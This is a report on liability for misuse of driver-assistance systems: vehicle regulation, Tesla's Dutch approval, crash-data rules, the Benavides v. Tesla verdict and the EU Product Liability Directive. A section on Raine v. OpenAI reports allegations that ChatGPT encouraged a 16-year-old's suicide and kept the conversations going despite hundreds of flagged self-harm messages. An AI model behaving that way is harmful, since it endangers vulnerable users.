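The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law, which differs greatly between countries. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects once the cars are on the road. If customers crash while ignoring the manual, the maker can then argue that the drivers were at fault and the car was not defective.

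When NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot investigation in 2022, it stated that a driver's misuse of a vehicle does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design or operation makes the misuse foreseeable. A federal appeals court had already applied the same idea in *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about trucks whose wheels broke, often when the trucks were overloaded. The court held that failures caused by owners' reasonably foreseeable abuse could count towards a defect.

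NHTSA can find a safety defect even when drivers misuse a system, but it must show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk and have evidence that the misuse was predictable. Before Tesla's 2023 recall, it drew that evidence from hundreds of crashes.

This approach lets a maker try a new design without waiting for permission, but it means the evidence comes largely from crashes. NHTSA also has no performance standard for driver monitoring, although it told the NTSB that it has enough expertise to write one.

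### UN Regulation 171 and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under UN Regulation 171, the main check on Level 2 systems comes before sale, when an approval authority reviews the system's boundaries and its safeguards against misuse. The carmaker then reports on how the system performs in use. The driver remains responsible for driving at all times, even with an approved system.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A Level 2 car cannot meet this test, however well it drives, because it needs someone to monitor it.

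For each function that passes, the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, which gives the operational design domain legal force. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the car behaves. While the function is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so if it runs a red light, the authorities pursue the company.

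The user still has duties, such as insuring the car and being fit to take over. The user's immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed runs out, so a user who sleeps through the request becomes legally responsible for a car they are not controlling.

| | US defect law | UN Regulation 171 | UK Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All vehicles and their equipment | Level 2 | Cars that need no human monitoring |
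| Main check | After sale | Before sale, then through reports | Before use, then through monitoring |
| Responsible for a Level 2 car's driving | Driver, under state law | Driver | Outside the authorisation scheme |
| Treatment of misuse | Foreseeable misuse may reveal a defect | Maker must guard against foreseeable misuse | Makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car as self-driving |

A company can also commit an offence under the UK Act by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information. The government had planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

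### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Several of its functions go beyond existing rules. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, notes that the car may adapt its speed to other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. The rules are also written for separate functions, whereas Tesla's software works as a single system.

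Under Article 39 of the EU vehicle approval regulation, a national authority can provisionally approve a new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is valid in that country, other countries may accept it, and an EU committee decides whether to extend it to all member states. Ford's BlueCruise got its European approval under this article.

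The driver remains responsible and may take both hands off the wheel, but must be able to grab it immediately. According to the RDW, sensors check the driver's eyes and whether their hands are available, and the system temporarily locks out drivers who remain inattentive. The RDW also says that the American and European versions of Tesla's system are not comparable. This equally weakens American crashes as evidence against the European version and Tesla's American safety figures as evidence for it.

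The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared Tesla's test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents", according to the RDW.

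Even this much testing doesn't settle whether the system is safe. The people driving the test vehicles may have been more careful than ordinary owners. The 24 million kilometres average only about 600 per car, so few drivers had much time to become complacent. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so about 0.12 deaths would be expected in 24 million kilometres of average driving. A clean record over that distance is therefore almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The RDW also does not define what counts as a relevant incident.

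The RDW has also softened its claim. It first said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than" other driver assistance systems, and later that the system was "at least as safe as" the others, which is easier to support.

Outsiders cannot check either one. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The RDW says manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during approval, which limits what it can publish.

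### Objections and the vote on 15 December

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group in Brussels, has led the opposition. Its letter to the RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), objects that the system appears to go beyond even the next planned amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that a committee that meets in private could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe.

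ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* asks for public evidence that the system improves safety and creates no new risks. It points out that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires. It argues that the American investigations and footage from Dutch roads show that the system's behaviour creates new risks.

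Article 39 requires equivalent safety, but ETSC wants an improvement. ETSC is responding to the RDW's own statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. That benefit depends on correct use, and the dispute is largely about how people will use the system after it has driven them without trouble for months.

The most concrete objection has been about speed. Drivers could set the system to travel at up to 50 per cent above the posted limit, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In September, ETSC (2026) argued that this speed-offset function breached UN and EU rules, and urged governments to reject it.

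After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla cut the maximum offset to 10 per cent, tightened driver monitoring and dropped the name Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The smaller offset reduces the danger but doesn't fully answer ETSC's legal objection, because the car can still exceed the speed limit. The name change matters because Regulation 171 discourages misleading terms.

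Tesla's case now depends on these changes, the data that the RDW reviewed and the record on Dutch roads. Prior approval allowed European governments to obtain a lower speed setting, stricter monitoring and a new name while the decision was still pending. NHTSA would have to build a defect case before it could obtain similar changes.

As of 5 December 2026, the committee has not voted. It held no vote at two earlier meetings, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026). The next meeting has been postponed to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

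Nearly a dozen countries besides the Netherlands have approved the system nationally, but most are small. France, with about 15 per cent of the EU's population, said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, and it has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, including the Dutch one.

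Regulation 171 normally requires a performance report at least once a year, but the RDW is requiring one from Tesla every month for now. If the committee approves the system, these reports should show more about its safety than the tests did, as long as Tesla's cars record the right data.

### Two BlueCruise crashes and the missing data

To tell whether a crash came from driver misuse or a defect, an investigator needs to know whether the system was on, what it detected, whether it warned the driver and how the driver responded. The NTSB struggled to establish these facts for the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024.

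In San Antonio, the car's BlueCruise module did not record the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented it from saving the data, but police photographs and video show the hazard lights flashing afterwards, so the car still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the module had no recording. The data the car sent separately to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

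In Philadelphia, the module did record the crash, but Ford had designed it to keep only two seconds of data from before the crash. This was too little for investigators to establish how the car ahead had moved before it swerved around the stationary vehicles. The forward camera's images had very low resolution, and the data streamed to Ford covered none of the trip.

Ford had also chosen not to record whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on, so the NTSB had to infer it from the car's speed. To retrieve the surviving data, Ford had to obtain a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have told whether BlueCruise was on.

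None of this broke American rules. Nearly all new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, which stores basic facts such as speed around the time of a crash. NHTSA amended its standard for these recorders in December 2024, extending the recording period before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raising the sampling rate from two to ten times a second. The standard still does not require any data on Level 2 systems. The government had planned to consider adding such data, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

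In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require records of when a Level 2 system was available, when it was on and when it blocked a driver from switching it on, along with its alerts and faults. Records of blocked attempts would be especially useful for studying safeguards because they would show how often drivers try to use a system where it is not available. They would also give researchers a starting point for measuring false blocks.

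### Crash reports and redactions

Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the driver or the system switched the automation off just before impact. The requirement covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow.

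A maker can report only the crashes that it knows about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total. The next highest maker reported 99, and nine makers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's systems may crash more often, but the NTSB suspected that Tesla reported more crashes because it received more data from its cars. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from that data, whereas Ford's data stream did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

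The Philadelphia car called the emergency services automatically after the crash, but the data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on, and Ford learned of the crash a month later. A maker that detects every crash therefore looks worse in the figures than one that waits for a complaint. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically of crashes that fall under the order.

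Makers can also keep parts of their reports from the public by claiming confidential business information. Popa describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, in which a Tesla stopped in a live motorway lane and another vehicle hit it. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was on and the car was at 0 mph, but redacted the account of what happened, the software version and the field on the system's operating area.

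An outsider would need those details to tell whether the car was within its intended conditions, and whether a later update dealt with the fault. NHTSA can read the full reports and act on them, but the redactions make it hard for anyone else to judge whether it should have acted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same concern about three more reports in November.

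### Recorder rules in Europe

The European Union has required event data recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the recorders must store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rules cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, though they do not mention partial automation. The Mach-E was already on sale before July 2022, and the Philadelphia crash happened before July 2024, so a European version of that car would not have had to meet these rules. A new car sold in Europe today should keep much more than two seconds of such data.

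However, European law restricts how data from these recorders can be used. The data must be anonymous, and authorities may use them only for accident research and analysis. This protects drivers from being monitored through their cars. It also means a recorder designed to show regulators how a system fails across many crashes may be less helpful to someone claiming compensation for one crash.

Level 3 cars need a further record because the person in the driving seat may not be responsible for the driving. UN Regulation 157 requires these cars to store the time of each activation, takeover request and driver override. An investigator can use that log to tell whether a user ignored a request to take over or never received one.

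## How courts divide fault between user and maker

In the United States, people injured in a crash can sue the driver, the carmaker or both for compensation, and a jury often divides the blame. The best-documented case about driver assistance is Benavides v. Tesla, in which a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 death.

### What an injured person has to prove

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the Florida law that governed the case. Other states' rules differ in detail.

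A product has a manufacturing defect if something went wrong in making that particular unit. It has a design defect if the fault lies in the plan for every unit. Florida courts use two tests for design defects:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee.
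- Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

A maker can still be liable for a soundly designed product if it fails to warn users adequately. Makers do not have to warn of dangers that are obvious or that the user already knows about.

Both design tests hold the maker responsible for some misuse. A carmaker can predict that drivers will look at their phones, so it has to account for that. But it does not have to make a foolproof car, and Florida courts have said that almost any product can injure someone if misused.

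The injured person must also prove causation by showing that the injury would not have happened without the defect and that the defect was a substantial factor in it. The defect need not be the main cause.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns a percentage of the blame to each party that contributed to the harm. Suppose a driver loses $10 million in a crash and the jury puts 67 per cent of the fault on him and 33 per cent on the maker. He could recover $3.3 million from the maker in California, but according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, he would get nothing in most states. A bystander who was not at fault would have no such deduction.

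### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road with Autopilot on. The road has two lanes, no median, several curves and hardly any lighting, and people often walk along it or park beside it. Tesla ruled out such roads in its manual, but the software let him use Autopilot there.

On such roads, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

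McGee was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

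McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact with only a visual alert.

Tesla relied heavily on McGee's use of the accelerator. But both sides agreed that he never pressed it more than 20 per cent of the way, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. He had overridden Autopilot's speed limit, but the car kept steering. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the automatic emergency braking. Tesla said this braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, so it would not have reacted to the side of a parked car either way.

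### Road limits, strikeouts and causation

The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because it had no geofence, monitored drivers poorly and did not brake for obstacles outside its lane.

On the geofence, they pointed to General Motors' Super Cruise, which already had one, and to the NTSB's 2017 recommendation. Tesla repeated its argument that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes a 2023 post in which Tesla said customers were "far safer by having the choice".

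Florida courts judge a product by what was known and possible when the maker built it. Super Cruise shows that makers could limit driver-assistance systems to certain roads by 2019. It helps the victims more under the risk-utility test than under the consumer-expectation test, because it does not show that ordinary buyers expected such a limit.

The evidence on driver monitoring was more specific to McGee. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, or about once every four days. He could end one of these "strikeouts" by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, and he often did. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's cars had recorded all this, but the company had not restricted his use much or given him extra training.

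Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims, thought the week-long suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day. A suspension seems plausible given his record, but it would only have meant that he was driving without Autopilot. Cummings and the victims' other expert, Alan Moore, conceded that he might still have reached for his phone. They also accepted that a geofence would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

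The victims therefore had to argue that Autopilot had changed how McGee behaved. He testified that he thought of it as a copilot that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. A driver who has to steer also has a strong reason to look up quickly, because the car soon drifts. Judge Beth Bloom decided this was enough for a jury to consider, even though nobody could be certain what McGee would have done in a different car.

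Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car could have prevented the crash, and cited tests of the most advanced 2019 models at McGee's speed. Those tests are good evidence against the claim about braking but much weaker evidence on the other two claims, because they do not show whether McGee would have been watching the road if automatic steering had been unavailable.

### Warnings, agreements and bystanders

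Tesla drivers had to switch on automatic steering in a menu and accept a message about its limits before using it for the first time. Each time they used it, another message told them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual contained several pages of warnings, some mentioning injury and death. Tesla argued that these warnings were more than enough because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking.

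Bloom thought Tesla was asking about the wrong danger. The danger of distracted driving is obvious, but the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision may not be, given its name and Tesla's statements about it. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself.

She also found that the on-screen messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning that someone could die if they did not do it. The manual did mention this, but McGee had not read it. In Florida, failure to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate, unless the maker's own choices kept the user from reading it. Cummings testified that the electronic manual was hard to use on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the matter to the jury.

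An agreement between a driver and a carmaker has even less effect on bystanders such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had not accepted any message or bought anything from Tesla. Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over a maker's failure to warn someone else.

The plaintiffs had no dealings with Tesla and had never relied on its statements, so Judge Bloom dismissed their claim that the company had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do.

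A waiver may not stop the user from suing either. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, says that contract terms do not bar or reduce valid claims for injuries caused by defective new products. Warnings and agreements can still be evidence that a user knew the risk, which can increase the user's share of the fault.

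### From 33 per cent to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum, so he was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo's injuries and the rest for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla owes 33 per cent of that, or $42.57 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists Tesla's share as $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate.

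The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. It imposed these on Tesla alone, so the 67 per cent does not reduce them. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million total reported in the headlines.

Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, says the cap should be based on Tesla's own share of those damages. It also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to about the amount of compensation when that amount is already large.

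| Basis for punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

To illustrate the problem, the Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages, which would be a strange result. But a maker's recklessness is no less serious because a careless driver was also involved, and a cap on punitive damages based on the maker's share of fault would punish the same conduct less whenever the driver was more at fault.

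### Tesla's appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was solely to blame, that the car met or exceeded every industry standard, and that the victims' lawyers had turned the jury against the company with evidence about Elon Musk, other crashes and the handling of crash data. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

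The dispute over data has gone against Tesla since the trial. Tesla pointed out in its motion that Bloom had earlier rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, she sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist.

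Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, with support from Florida, Alabama, Georgia, the Chamber and other business groups. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

The Chamber's main argument is that liability could lead makers to drop useful safety features. The victims claimed that a car with Autopilot needs a geofence, not that every car does, so Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by leaving Autopilot out. But makers could drop partial automation and keep other safety features, so the Chamber's argument would be stronger if partial automation clearly prevented crashes that those features do not.

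Tesla's best chance may be on punitive damages. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for conduct reckless enough to be comparable to manslaughter. In Tesla v. Banner (2025), a case about the Delray Beach crash, a state appeals court refused to let the driver's family seek them. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

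### The juries in Los Angeles and Riverside

Tesla won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. Neither jury decided the questions that the Miami jury answered.

| | Los Angeles, April 2023 | Riverside, October 2023 | Miami, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured people | Driver | Driver, who died, and two passengers | Two bystanders, one of whom died |
| Legal question | Negligence, fraud and breach of contract | Manufacturing defect affecting the steering | Design defect and failure to warn |
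| Tesla's main answer | Driver ignored clear instructions | Driver had drunk alcohol, and Autopilot may not have been on | Driver was reckless and overrode the system |
| Result | Tesla not at fault | No manufacturing defect, by 9 votes to 3 | Tesla 33 per cent at fault |

Justine Hsu sued Tesla after her Model S veered into the median of a Los Angeles street. Tesla relied on its manual, which told drivers not to use automatic steering on city streets, and on the message that drivers had to accept (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash*). Jurors later told Reuters they thought Tesla had warned drivers and that distraction was to blame, Carrier Management reported. Because Tesla had warned Hsu herself, the warnings counted for more against her than they could against a bystander.

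In the Riverside case, Micah Lee's Model 3 suddenly left a highway at 65 mph and hit a palm tree. Lee's passengers, like the victims in Miami, were not driving, so the presence of an innocent victim does not by itself explain why Tesla lost in Miami but won in Riverside. But the Riverside jury had to decide only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, not whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to misuse it.

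In Benavides, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before trial because nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The Miami jury therefore never considered the one question that Tesla won in Riverside. The three verdicts are compatible because a car can be built exactly as intended and still be badly designed.

### A fully pressed accelerator in Texas

In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

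The victim was as innocent as Benavides Leon, but the victim's family would have a harder time proving causation against Tesla. McGee pressed the accelerator only partway, and Autopilot kept steering, but a fully pressed accelerator will drive almost any car forward, with or without driver assistance. A geofence would probably have made no difference if the driver would have pressed the pedal anyway.

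The finding does not rule out every claim. A court would still need to know why the driver pressed the pedal. If he mistook it for the brake after Autopilot did something alarming, Autopilot could be one of the causes. If he mistook the pedals for an unrelated reason, the family might argue that the car should have limited its acceleration towards an obstacle. They would have to show that this separate safeguard was a reasonable design and would have worked at full throttle.

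### Breach of terms in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has cited ChatGPT's terms of use in its defense, much as Tesla cited its manual. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its design was defective.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited all users from using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. In the terms, OpenAI also told users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

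The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued. As with the evidence of McGee's 23 strikeouts, the victims' lawyers argue that the company had a record of the misuse and did too little about it.

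OpenAI could use a breach of its terms in three ways, each with a weakness. It could argue that the user broke a contract, but the terms may not bind a 16-year-old, because California lets minors cancel most agreements. It could argue that the user misused the product, but California's model jury instruction requires the maker to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm suggests that the company did foresee such misuse. OpenAI's best use of the terms may therefore be to argue comparative fault, though a jury would judge a 16-year-old by the standard of a reasonably careful person of his age.

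The Raines also have to show that product law applies to a chatbot. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims over the design of a chatbot app that her son had used before his suicide. The judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in its conversations. That distinction may be hard to draw when the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote. Courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling, which came before any trial. OpenAI has only stated its defences in its answer and would still have to prove them.

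Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages. If the states prove their claims about its marketing, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a vulnerable teenager using ChatGPT.

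### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

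A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. The recitals also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A European court could still decide that McGee's conduct went beyond a lapse of concentration.

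Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame. If someone else was partly to blame, the maker still owes the injured person the full amount, but may then try to recover some of it from that other person under national law.

Under this rule, with the same losses and the same finding of a defect, Tesla would have owed the victims in Benavides the whole $129 million in compensation, not 33 per cent of it. It would then have been up to Tesla to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for grief and pain than American juries do.

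Under the directive, companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, so a clause saying that people use a chatbot at their own risk would not block a claim. The chatbot's terms could still help to show what the maker told users, or that an adult user was at fault.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as crash data. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can try to disprove this. The maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later software update.

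The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant who missed an interview because a manager relied on a faulty chatbot summary could not claim under it, even if the manager's shortcut was foreseeable. Her claim would usually be against the employer, under other laws.
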